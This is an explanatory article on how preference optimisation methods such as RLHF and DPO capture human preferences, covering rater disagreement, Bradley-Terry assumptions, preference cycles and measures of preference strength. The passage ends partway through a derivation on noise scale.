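# Measuring how completely preference optimisation captures human preferences

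## What does it mean for a trained model to capture human preferences?

Preference optimisation is a stage in the training of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language model assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a text and writes by drawing from those probabilities. It is first trained, in a long stage, to predict text, mostly from the internet. After this stage, it is fluent but follows instructions badly. Developers then usually train it to imitate answers that people wrote (supervised fine-tuning). In the preference optimisation stage that follows, people pick the better of two answers to the same prompt, and training shifts the model's probabilities towards the kind of answer they picked.

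*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) explains that working with comparisons is practical because judging which of two answers is better is often easier than writing an expert answer. But each comparison records only one bit of information, and what people want from an answer is usually more complicated than that. Measuring how completely a model captures human preferences means finding out what was lost, either when someone recorded the comparison or when the model trained on it.

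### From raters to preference pairs

Preference optimisation trains a model on preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt $x$, a preferred answer $y_w$ (w for "winning") and a rejected answer $y_l$ (l for "losing"). For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to produce these pairs for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI. To save time, each contractor ranked four to nine answers at once, and the researchers split each ranking into all its pairs, so nine answers yield 36 comparisons. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), the source of a widely used Anthropic dataset, crowdworkers instead talked with a model. At each turn they chose the more helpful and honest of two replies, or the more harmful one when their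 task was to provoke bad behaviour.

The preference a pair records therefore depends on the question the rater had to answer. Ouyang and colleagues told the InstructGPT contractors to put helpfulness first when they labelled training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first when they judged the finished model, so the same people expressed different preferences at the two stages. Even under one set of instructions, the contractors agreed with each other only about 73% of the time. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns against treating such labels as ground truth, as one would the answers in a mathematical dataset, because two reasonable annotators may disagree.

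When several people judge the same pair, the natural summary is the rater share $\alpha$, the fraction who prefer the answer that ends up with the preferred label. Few datasets keep it. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) observe in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* that the vast majority either use one rater per pair or publish only the aggregate, in which $y_w$ is the majority's choice. For *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) obtained the individual votes behind two datasets, MultiPref (four raters per pair) and HelpSteer2 (three to five). Excluding pairs on which no rater had more than a slight preference, they found that raters chose opposite answers on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. The original public release of HelpSteer2 leaves out the pairs with high disagreement.

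### The Bradley-Terry model

To train on comparisons one needs a rule that connects them to something a model can optimise. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that each answer has a hidden score $r(x,y)$ and that the chance of someone preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ depends only on the difference between the two scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

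The symbol $\succ$ means "is better than, in the rater's judgment", and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a difference of about 0.4 gives 60%, and a difference of about 2.2 gives 90%. The inverse formula, $\log\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}$, turns a rater share $\alpha$ into a score difference.

This assumption is stronger than it looks. Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, give an example in which people prefer A to B with probability 0.6 and B to C with probability 0.7. Under the model, they must then prefer A to C with probability of about 0.78. The model also rules out cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in their survey of the methods, *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, note that real preferences do form cycles, typically because a different attribute of the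 answers decides each comparison. The formula also gives each answer a single score, so it cannot represent differences between raters.

### RLHF and direct preference optimisation

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the Bradley-Terry model in two steps. First, developers train a reward model, a separate network that takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a score, by adjusting it until its score differences predict the labels as well as possible. Then they train the language model by trial and error: it writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm, usually proximal policy optimisation (PPO), makes high-scoring answers more likely. Left alone, this process drifts towards odd text that happens to score well. The objective therefore includes a penalty for moving away from the reference model, the model as it stood before preference training, a device that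 *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) already used:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to answer $y$, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the same probability for the reference model, and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the answers the model in training writes, so it grows as the two models' probabilities diverge. The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly this divergence is penalised, so a large $\beta$ keeps the model close to where it started.

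RLHF is laborious and often unstable, and Rafailov and colleagues found a way around most of it. Their method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), has since become, according to the review *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026), a standard alternative for models whose weights are public. The derivation starts from the fact that the objective above has an exact solution. The best possible model reweights the reference model by the exponential of the reward:

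$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

The term $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Nobody can compute it in practice, because it is a sum over every possible answer. But one can solve the equation for the reward instead:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, and $Z(x)$ is the same for both, so it cancels. What remains is a formula for the probability of a human label in terms of the two language models alone. Fitting that formula to the dataset by maximum likelihood gives the DPO loss, the quantity that training pushes down:

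$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\hat r(y_w) - \hat r(y_l)\big)\Big]$$

Here $\hat r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$ is the implicit reward of an answer $y$ to the prompt $x$. It measures how much more probable the answer has become since preference training began. The difference between the two implicit rewards is the implicit reward margin. Training increases this margin and pushes hardest on the pairs where it is negative, meaning the model has so far moved in the wrong direction.

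The implicit reward measures how much an answer's probability has changed relative to the reference model. An answer that started out very improbable can have a high implicit reward and still be improbable, so a positive margin does not guarantee that the model gives the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one. The share of pairs in which it does is the model's ranking accuracy. The only human input to the loss is the choice of which answer is labelled $y_w$, so the loss includes neither $\alpha$ nor how strongly anyone prefers that answer.

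### Win rate

Developers mostly judge a trained model by its win rate, which is how often a judge prefers its answer to a baseline's answer to the same prompt. Ouyang and colleagues used win rate as their main metric, with people as judges. The largest InstructGPT model beat GPT-3, the model it started from, 85% of the time.

Human judges are slow and expensive, so for most purposes another language model now does the judging. Rafailov and colleagues used GPT-4 to compare model summaries of Reddit posts with human-written ones, and reported a win rate of about 61% for DPO and 57% for PPO. To check GPT-4's judgments, they also had people compare DPO and PPO summaries directly. The human raters preferred DPO 58% of the time. GPT-4 preferred it 54% of the time with a prompt that mentioned conciseness and 47% with a plainer one, so which method won depended on the prompt's wording. On individual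 summary pairs, GPT-4 agreed with humans about as often as humans agreed with each other, which was 65% of the time in these comparisons.

The difficulty remains with newer judges. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 of them, including leading models from the spring of 2026. On MT-Bench, a common set of comparisons with expert labels, the judges matched the human verdict roughly 79 to 85% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was between 0.38 and 0.51. Norman and colleagues acknowledge that part of the gap between the two measures follows from how kappa is calculated, but "85% agreement" is still less impressive than it sounds. Some judges also favoured whichever answer came in a particular position. Gemini 2.5 Flash did so by 12.5 percentage points, even though it gave nearly the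 same verdicts each time it was rerun.

Zhang and Ranganath nonetheless make a good argument for win rate. They argue that a score based only on preference data should rise when people are more likely to prefer the model's answer, and should weight each answer by how often the model writes it. They prove that only win rate, or a version of it that rescales the preference probabilities, meets both requirements. Accuracy on a fixed list of pairs fails the second, since the model may never write either answer in a pair. They also show that DPO does not optimise win rate directly, so its loss can improve while the win rate does not.

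However, their proof concerns an average. A 60% win rate can mean that every judge prefers the new model on 60% of prompts, or that 60% of judges always prefer it and the rest never do.

### Order, strength and range

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether it is safe to take a common painkiller after two glasses of wine. One response answers directly in a single sentence. The other is a cautious answer that lists the circumstances that would change the advice and suggests asking a pharmacist. Ten raters compare the two, and six prefer the direct answer. The dataset then contains one preference pair, with the direct answer as $y_w$ and the cautious one as $y_l$.

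That pair records the order of the two answers. If the trained model ranks the direct answer above the cautious one, it has learned the information in the label, and one can check this without knowing more about the ten raters.

The pair no longer shows how strong the preference was. A 9–1 split would have produced the same pair as the 6–4 split, although under the Bradley-Terry model the score difference is about 2.2 for 9–1 and 0.4 for 6–4. If the dataset held all ten votes, the DPO loss on them would be lowest at an implicit reward margin of 0.4. With only the single label, the loss keeps falling however large the margin grows. A model trained on thousands of similar prompts might still learn the split statistically if a different rater labels each one. Labelling by majority vote undermines this too, because it turns a modest lean towards the direct answer into nearly uniform labels for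 it.

How much each rater cared is also lost, and even the ten separate votes would not show it. The six may have found the direct answer slightly quicker to read, while the four thought it might put somebody in hospital. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, compare two pairs of answers on which nearly everyone agrees. The better answer corrects a spelling mistake in one pair and dangerous medical advice in the other. Because the same share of raters prefers the better answer in each pair, Bradley-Terry assigns the two improvements the same importance. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no training method can reliably find the best model from labels that record only which answer each rater preferred, because they do not show which improvements are worth trading for others.

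Range concerns the four people in ten who preferred the cautious answer. A model with exactly the right margin does not necessarily give each answer in proportion to the number of people who prefer it. Suppose the reference model found both answers equally likely. By the formula for the optimal model, a score difference of 0.4 at $\beta = 1$ makes the direct answer 1.5 times as likely as the cautious one, which matches the 6–4 split. At $\beta = 0.1$, one of the values Rafailov and colleagues tried, the ratio is 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58 to 1, so the model almost never writes the cautious answer even though it has the order and strength right.

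Disagreement between raters would matter less if it came mostly from mistakes. Zhang, Wang and colleagues examined a sample of the disagreements in their two datasets by hand and concluded that most came from the raters' own tastes and from ambiguous prompts, with errors a minority. Some were disputes over whether the model should comply or refuse, which is similar to choosing between a direct and a cautious answer. Yet the reward models they tested favoured one response about as strongly when raters were divided as when they agreed. DPO has no separate reward model, but as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes, it inherits the problem because it contains no theory of whose preferences count. Preference coverage, meaning how much of a population's range of preferences is present in a dataset or survives in a trained model, therefore needs its own measure.

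Win rate, the usual test of success, does not measure how completely a model captures the raters' preferences. Suppose the ten raters, six of whom prefer the direct answer and four the cautious one, compare each model with a baseline that always gives the cautious answer. A model that always gives the direct answer wins 60% of the time. A model that gives the direct answer 60% of the time and the cautious answer otherwise scores 56%, counting ties as half a win. The first model scores higher even though it never gives the answer that four of the raters prefer.

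## How consistent are the preference labels themselves?

Every test of what a model learned from preference pairs compares the model with the labels, so unreliable labels limit what the test can show. If coin flips decided a fifth of the labels in a test set, even a model that ranked all the other pairs correctly would match only about 90% of the labels. Before training on a dataset, researchers therefore check how often raters agree, whether a ranking stays the same when the raters change, whether the preferences fit into a single order, and whether a separately trained reward model scores the same answers higher.

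A dataset can fail these checks because raters made errors, some pairs were ambiguous or nearly tied, or people want different things from a chatbot. More careful labelling removes errors but not differences in what people want.

### Agreement between raters

Raw agreement is how often two raters choose the same answer. With only two answers to choose from, raters who flip coins agree half the time, so researchers often correct for chance with a statistic such as Cohen's kappa:

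$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if the raters chose independently but used each label as often as they actually did. The 73% agreement among the InstructGPT contractors corresponds to a kappa of about 0.46 if they picked the first and second answers equally often. Fleiss' kappa extends the calculation to more than two raters.

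Kappa can be low even when raters are careful, because people's preferences differ. Suppose 60% of a large population prefer the direct answer to the painkiller question and 40% prefer the cautious one. If everyone reports their preference correctly, two people drawn at random agree with probability $0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 0.52$, which gives a kappa of only 0.04.

Comparing agreement on objective and subjective preferences helps to separate mistakes from differences in taste. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes a large effort to curate preference data, reports that labels from people alone reached 81% agreement on objective preferences and 76% on subjective ones. Labels from a language model alone reached 75% and 63%, while a process that combined people, a language model and retrieval reached 93% and 84%. The gain on objective preferences suggests that many of the original disagreements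 were errors, since better checking removed them. Some of the gain could also come from raters relying on the same aids, which makes labels more uniform without making them right.

Showing raters the same pair twice reveals their own inconsistency more directly. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) did this in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, using images rather than text. Fifteen specialists in Chinese painting, five for each of three categories, compared pairs of paintings on overall quality and on aspects such as composition and brush technique. They could choose either painting or declare a tie. When each expert saw 30 pairs again, they made the same choice between 78.3% and 93.3% of the time. Fleiss' kappa between experts was 0.373, and all five experts in a category agreed on 42.4% of the pairs.

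The experts' own inconsistency does not seem large enough to explain that figure. The least consistent expert repeated 78% of their choices, which corresponds to giving their usual answer about 88% of the time. Five people at that level with identical tastes would all agree on roughly half of the pairs, and more if some were more consistent. So the experts probably differed in taste, which fits what Zhang, Wang and colleagues found when they read disagreements over chatbot answers.

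### Splitting the raters in half

Raters who often disagree can still produce a stable ranking together. To test this, Zhao and colleagues repeatedly split the five experts in each category into two groups and ranked the 50 paintings separately from each group's choices. They computed the Spearman correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 when the orders are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation averaged 0.836.

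The same experts had also scored every painting from 1 to 5, and rankings based on those scores correlated at only 0.757. One reason is that the experts used the scale differently. The average score ranged from 2.30 for one expert to 3.65 for another, and the share of extreme scores (1 or 5) ranged from 10% to 81%. Asking which of two paintings is better avoids this problem because it doesn't require a scale.

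This is good evidence that comparisons are a reliable way to rank things, at least paintings. The experts scored the paintings first and compared them after a two-day break, so familiarity may have helped the comparisons a little. They also spent about 108 hours comparing and 7 hours scoring, but comparisons kept their advantage when Zhao and colleagues equalised the number of judgments.

The result applies less clearly to language model data. For each quality, a painting appeared in about 24 pairs and five experts judged every pair, so individual errors averaged out. In most preference datasets, one rater compares two answers to a prompt, and often neither answer appears again. Errors can then average out only across prompts, during training.

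A ranking can also be stable when a large minority disagrees with it. If 60% of a large population prefer one answer, two large random halves of that population will almost always both rank it first. The correlation between the halves would be close to perfect, even though 40% of the people disagree with the ranking.

### How consistent raters can produce a cycle

A majority vote can produce a three-way cycle (A beats B, B beats C, C beats A) even when no individual rater has made a mistake. Suppose three raters compare three answers to the painkiller question: the direct one (A), the cautious one (B), and one that asks how many tablets the person means to take (C).

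| Rater | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Each rater's order is consistent. Raters 1 and 3 prefer A to B, raters 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and raters 2 and 3 prefer C to A. Every comparison therefore has a two-to-one majority, but the majorities form a cycle. Ramon Llull noticed this problem in his thirteenth-century writings on church elections, and Condorcet formalised it in 1785 as the voting paradox.

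No single score per answer can represent this cycle, because any order of the three answers contradicts at least one of the majorities. Fitted to the nine votes, the Bradley-Terry model gives all three answers the same score, so it predicts an even split on every pair when the real split is two to one. At its optimum, DPO also gives the three answers equal implicit rewards, which leaves their relative probabilities the same as in the reference model. Training would have the same result if everybody had liked the three answers equally.

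One person's preferences can also form a cycle if they decide each comparison on a different attribute. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) constructs such cycles from UltraFeedback, a public dataset with four answers per prompt and separate scores for qualities such as helpfulness and honesty. The researchers chose three answers so that each beat another on a different quality, then trained models that describe an answer with several numbers instead of one. A version with only two numbers still failed to capture the cycles. Because these cycles are artificial, they don't show how often people form them, but ordinary data does contain answers that beat each other on different qualities.

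### Weak and strong transitivity

Because raters differ and people change their minds, most tests of transitivity use the share of choices that favour each answer. Write $p_{AB}$ for the share that prefers A to B. Weak stochastic transitivity is the condition

$$p_{AB} \ge \tfrac12 \ \text{ and } \ p_{BC} \ge \tfrac12 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p_{AC} \ge \tfrac12$$

Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025), in *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, explain that this holds exactly when one can give every option a score that puts the majority's choice higher in every pair. Strong stochastic transitivity starts from the same two majorities but requires more of the third share:

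$$p_{AC} \ge \max(p_{AB},\, p_{BC})$$

The Bradley-Terry model always satisfies the strong condition. So does any other model that gives each answer one score and adds independent noise from the same distribution to each score.

Song and colleagues also use a condition that does not assume a shared score. It allows any mixture of consistent orders, such as a population in which everyone has their own ranking. For three options, this requires $p_{AB} + p_{BC} - p_{AC} \le 1$ for every way of labelling the options A, B and C. The earlier example, in which 60% prefer A to B and 70% prefer B to C, shows how much the conditions differ.

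| Assumption | Share that must prefer A to C |
|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry model | about 78% |
| Strong stochastic transitivity | at least 70% |
| Weak stochastic transitivity | at least 50% |
| Any mixture of consistent orders | at least 30% |

If the real share is 65%, the weak condition holds but the strong one fails. A single-score model can still rank all three answers correctly, but it must get the strength of at least one preference wrong. If the share is 40%, the majorities form a cycle, and the model must also get the order of at least one pair wrong. That 40% could occur even if each person's preferences were perfectly consistent.

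The mixture condition gives a partial test for error. A consistent rater can agree with at most two of the three steps in a cycle, so if all raters are consistent, the shares favouring each step cannot average more than two thirds. If 80% of raters favoured each step, some of them must have contradicted themselves. The test needs many raters on all three pairs, which few datasets have.

### How often do cycles occur?

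Many preference datasets cannot reveal cycles. To find one, researchers need at least three answers to the same prompt and a separate judgment on each pair. The InstructGPT contractors ranked whole sets of answers, so the pairs taken from each ranking cannot form a cycle, even if the contractors' separate judgments of those pairs would have.

*LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) assembles 1.3 million human preference pairs on questions that need long answers. Most of them come from SHP-2, a collection of Reddit and Stack Exchange posts that treats one comment as preferred to another if it appeared later but has a higher score. These labels have the same limitation that they cannot form a cycle, because they are derived from scores.

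Jahan and colleagues tested AI judges, rather than human labels, for cycles. GPT-4o's verdicts violated transitivity in 4.7% of cases, Llama 4's in 12.2% and Gemini 2.5's in 15.3%. When A has beaten B and B has beaten C, a judge that flipped a coin for the last pair would complete a cycle half the time. The judges tested date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better.

Some of the cycles probably come from position bias. A judge that always chose the first answer would create a cycle by picking A from "A or B", B from "B or C" and C from "C or A". Gemini and Llama had the most cycles, and their agreement with the human labels fell by nearly two percentage points when Jahan and colleagues swapped the order of the answers, while GPT-4o's agreement barely changed.

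Near ties are another likely cause. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) varied the order of the answers to limit position bias and still found intransitive choices on UltraFeedback. The rate was 10.8% for a Llama 3 judge with 8 billion parameters and 7.6% for one with 70 billion. In a separate experiment, judges compared pairs of answers that followed a set of formatting instructions equally well. They declared a tie in only 2.4 to 7.3% of cases, although they gave the two answers identical scores 85 to 93% of the time when scoring them one by one.

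A judge that doesn't declare ties has to choose between equally good answers on some other basis, and tone is often enough to decide the verdict. Its labels may therefore record preferences that don't exist. When Tripathi and colleagues rewrote the losing answer to sound more assertive, more elaborate or more flattering, about 35% of pairwise verdicts flipped, compared with 9% when the judges scored answers separately.

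In the painting study, between 0.10% and 4.47% of each expert's triples violated transitivity. Most of the comparisons concerned one named quality, so the experts had little room to switch criteria from pair to pair, and they could also declare ties. Crowdworkers who have to pick the better chatbot answer overall may well be less consistent.

How to handle a cycle depends on its cause. *Skywork-Reward-V2* describes a pipeline that looks for clusters of contradictory labels, including cycles and near ties, and corrects or down-weights labels that contradict a reward model aligned with human judgments. This makes sense if those labels are mistakes, but it could remove the cycle produced by the three consistent raters above, which is evidence that they disagreed.

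### Can one ordering explain the inconsistencies?

Even if every rater shared one order, random variation in their choices would produce some violations. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) tests whether such noise is a sufficient explanation, using the choices of seven open-weight language models. Each model compared every pair from sets of 50 items, picking the funnier joke, the larger city, the isotope with the longer half-life, or the person whom a runaway car should sacrifice.

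Chawla and colleagues arranged the items in each triple by their overall win rates and measured how far the choices fell short of strong stochastic transitivity:

$$D = \text{average of } \max\big(\max(p_{AB}, p_{BC}) - p_{AC},\; 0\big)$$

They then simulated 1,000 datasets in which the chance of choosing an item depended only on the gap between the two items' overall win rates, as it would if choices followed a single ranking with noise. In nearly every combination of model and task, the real shortfall was larger than the simulated ones. It also remained when they held the prompt wording and item order fixed. For instance, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

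The size of the effect varied a lot. On the car dilemmas, OLMo 3 7B's average shortfall exceeded what noise would produce by about 0.09 on a probability scale of 0 to 1. For Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations, the excess was just 0.0002, small enough to treat its choices as a single ordering for any practical purpose.

Song and colleagues tested ten Llama 2 and Llama 3 models on simple gambles. In 600 tests of weak stochastic transitivity and the mixture condition, they found substantial evidence of a violation only 11 times, always in versions fine-tuned for chat or instructions. The two studies' results are compatible, because choices can satisfy weak stochastic transitivity and still violate strong stochastic transitivity. Choosing between gambles that differ only in prize and probability is also simpler than choosing whom a car should hit.

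Chawla and colleagues propose that a model's choices come from a mixture of several consistent orderings, much like the majority vote of the three raters. In most cases, this mixture predicted held-out pairs at least as well as a single Bradley-Terry score. They also fitted it to human answers to the car dilemmas and found three orderings, which averaging the answers into one ranking would hide. One, with a weight of 59%, favoured children and pregnant women. Another, with 26%, favoured law-abiding people of high status, such as doctors and executives, and the third had the remaining 15%.

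However, a model's choices can fit several orderings without reflecting several sets of values. DeepSeek-R1 14B's choices about city populations also fitted a mixture of orderings, with Denver third in two and 41st in another. Denver has only one population, so these conflicting ranks reflect confusion. Chawla and colleagues also acknowledge that they cannot fully distinguish a mixture from a single ordering with noise that is correlated across comparisons.

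### Agreement with an independent reward model

Researchers can also check labels without recruiting more raters, by scoring both answers in each pair with a reward model that wasn't used to label them. In *When Data Is the Algorithm* (2025), Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues did this for five public DPO datasets. In four of them (TuluDPO, ORPO, UltraFeedback and HelpSteer), the preferred answer got the higher score in only 70 to 80% of pairs. The rate was higher in the fifth, Code-Preference-Pairs, perhaps because syntax errors or missing features make the worse answer easier to spot.

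The agreement that Djuhera and colleagues observed does not by itself establish their conclusion that wrongly ordered pairs are common. Suppose individual human raters labelled a dataset, and any two of them would agree 73% of the time, like the InstructGPT contractors. A reward model that always predicted the majority's choice would then match between 73% and 84% of the labels. It would match 84% if the raters split about 84 to 16 on every pair, and 73% if they were unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest. So a perfect reward model and error-free labels could produce roughly the observed agreement. The comparison is loose, because UltraFeedback's labels came from GPT-4 and HelpSteer's from average ratings.

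The reward model can also be wrong, and it may share the biases of the mixture of preference datasets it was trained on. The size of the score difference is more informative than whether the model disagrees with the label. In HelpSteer the differences cluster around zero, which suggests near ties. A large difference in favour of the rejected answer is a better reason to suspect a wrong label.

AI judges reach a similar level on LFQA-HP-1M, where GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 4 each matched 68 to 69% of a sample of the human labels. A simple logistic regression on nine features of the answers, such as coherence and completeness, did about as well. Because such different methods reach similar accuracy, the remaining labels are probably hard for any method to predict from the answers, although these methods could also be missing the same things.

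Djuhera and colleagues then used the reward model's outputs to filter training data. Collecting ten human votes on each pair where the label and the reward model disagreed would reveal more about the cause of the disagreement. A 9–1 vote for the labelled answer would mean that the reward model was wrong, a 1–9 vote would mean that the label was wrong, and a 5–5 vote would mean that there was no error to correct.

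## How is the strength of a preference measured?

Researchers use the "strength" of a preference to mean how many people prefer an answer (9 out of 10 rather than 6 out of 10, for example), how much better each of them thinks it is, or how far apart a model scores the two answers. A preference can be strong by one of these measures and weak by another, so a result about one may not hold for the others.

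| Kind of strength | Where it comes from | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Graded label | A rater says that one answer is slightly better, better or much better | Raters may use the words differently |
| Rater share $\alpha$ | Several raters vote | A weak preference counts as much as a strong one |
| Rating difference | A rater scores each answer separately, and researchers subtract the scores | Raters use the scale differently |
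| Reward-model margin | A separate reward model scores both answers | The model may be wrong or biased |
| Implicit reward margin | A model trained with DPO supplies the implicit rewards | It depends on $\beta$, answer length and the amount of training |

MultiPref's labels grade the strength of a preference at two levels. In HelpSteer2, raters score each answer's helpfulness from 1 to 5, and Zhang and colleagues treat a difference of one point as a slight preference and a difference of two or more as a significant one. Rating differences can miss preferences that a direct comparison would reveal, because a rater who gives two answers five points each may still like one of them better.

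### Six strong votes against four weak ones

Suppose the ten raters in the painkiller example also grade their preferences, with 1 for "slightly better" and 3 for "much better".

| | Grade from the six who prefer the direct answer | Grade from the four who prefer the cautious answer | Rater share for the direct answer | Average grade in favour of the direct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 3 | 1 | 60% | +1.4 |
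| Case 2 | 1 | 3 | 60% | −0.6 |

Both cases produce the same preference pair, rater share and Bradley-Terry score difference of 0.4. But the average grade is higher for the direct answer in the first case and for the cautious answer in the second.

The average grade assumes that everyone means the same thing by "much better" and that a strong preference counts three times as much as a weak one, so it isn't automatically the better measure. In the second case, the cautious answer scores higher only if a strong preference counts more than 1.5 times as much as a weak one. Choosing this weight is partly an ethical decision, because it determines when a minority that cares a lot should outweigh a majority that cares a little.

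The two measures also differ when everyone agrees. If all ten raters find the direct answer slightly better, the rater share is 100% but the average grade is only 1.

### What raters mean by "much better"

HelpSteer3, an Nvidia dataset of more than 40,000 pairs of answers, is probably the largest public source of graded labels from people. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) describe it in *HelpSteer3-Preference*. Three to five people rated each pair from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). The scale has no zero, so raters could not call a tie.

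The grades cluster around −2 and 2 on general, scientific and programming prompts, which Scale AI's raters judged, but near zero on multilingual prompts, which raters from another company, Translated, judged. Wang, Zeng and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its raters to give firmer judgments, or that the multilingual prompts were easier and the answers therefore more alike. If the first explanation is right, "slightly better" from a Translated rater may mean the same as "better" from a Scale AI rater.

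Some raters say "much better" more readily than others. One way around this problem is to compare each rater's judgments only with that rater's other judgments. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) ranks comparisons by strength within groups from the same rater, then trains a reward model to give the stronger preferences larger margins. Because the method uses only the order within each group, it doesn't require raters to use the labels in the same way.

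Kaufmann and colleagues tried three signals of preference strength on MultiPref: the rater's stated strength, the agreement among the four raters of each pair, and response time, since people tend to decide faster when their preference is strong. Agreement did not require grouping the data by rater. They measured accuracy on RewardBench 2, a separate test of reward models, and averaged it over 30 training runs. Agreement improved accuracy by 3.0 percentage points over ordinary Bradley-Terry training. Stated strength improved it by 0.6 points, which could easily be chance, and response time did poorly. They think the extra work MultiPref's raters had to do, such as justifying their choices, may have obscured any link between response time and strength.

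This doesn't show that agreement is the truer measure of strength, because a stated grade would be noisier even if both measured the same thing. Agreement combines four people's judgments, whereas a stated grade comes from one person and has only two levels in MultiPref.

### Margins from reward models

Most datasets have neither grades nor multiple votes, so researchers often estimate strength from a reward model's margins. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, trained ten reward models on the same Anthropic dataset, each with the examples in a different random order. For every pair, they averaged the ten margins:

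$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{m=1}^{10}\big(r_m(x,y_w) - r_m(x,y_l)\big)$$

Here $r_m$ is the score from reward model $m$. The average margin was 9.16 for a pair in which the preferred answer was a refusal to give out a singer's home address and the rejected one included the address. It was 0.003 for a pair in which both answers to a request for a running routine were questions about what the user had in mind. For about a quarter of the pairs, the average was negative, meaning that the reward models on average scored the rejected answer higher even after training on the opposite label.

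To check these estimates, Wang, Zheng and colleagues sorted a separate set of pairs by average margin and asked GPT-4 to label them. GPT-4's label matched the original on 95.6% of the 500 pairs with the largest margins, 54.4% of those with margins near zero, and 16.4% of the 500 with the lowest margins. The margin is therefore a good guide to whether another judge will confirm a label. It is weaker evidence of how much better the preferred answer is, because a judge can be certain about a trivial difference such as a spelling mistake. Averaging removes only the randomness of training, so if training on the dataset makes all ten models score long answers higher, their average will too.

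A large margin can also hide a disagreement between raters. Zhang and colleagues trained a model to predict HelpSteer2's ratings, using one combined score for each answer. When raters agreed on the better answer, the predicted scores of the two answers differed by 1.57 points on average. The difference was 0.86 when most raters considered the answers equal. When some raters significantly preferred one answer and others significantly preferred the other, the difference was 1.34, closer to the figure for agreement than for a tie.

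Implicit reward margins are even harder to interpret as strength, partly because they depend on the length of the answers. An answer's log-probability is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens (words or pieces of words). Suppose training raises the log-probability of each token in the preferred answer by 0.1 and leaves the rejected answer unchanged. At $\beta = 0.05$, the margin is 0.5 if the preferred answer has 100 tokens and 2.0 if it has 400. The Bradley-Terry formula turns these margins into probabilities of 62% and 88%, although nothing suggests that people prefer the longer answer more strongly. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, remove this effect by dividing each answer's log-probability ratio by the number of tokens in that answer.

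### Why choices reveal only a ratio

Votes cannot show how much better one answer is, even if researchers collect a million of them. To see why, suppose that each answer has a true score but a person perceives it with some random error, and chooses whichever answer seems better at that moment. The perceived score of answer $y_i$ is

$$U_i = r(x,y_i) + q(x)\,\varepsilon_i$$

The random errors $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$ are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution, a standard choice because the difference between two such errors follows the logistic curve. The noise scale $q(x)$ sets how large the errors are for this prompt. The probability of choosing $y_1$ is then

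$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)}{q(x)}\right)$$

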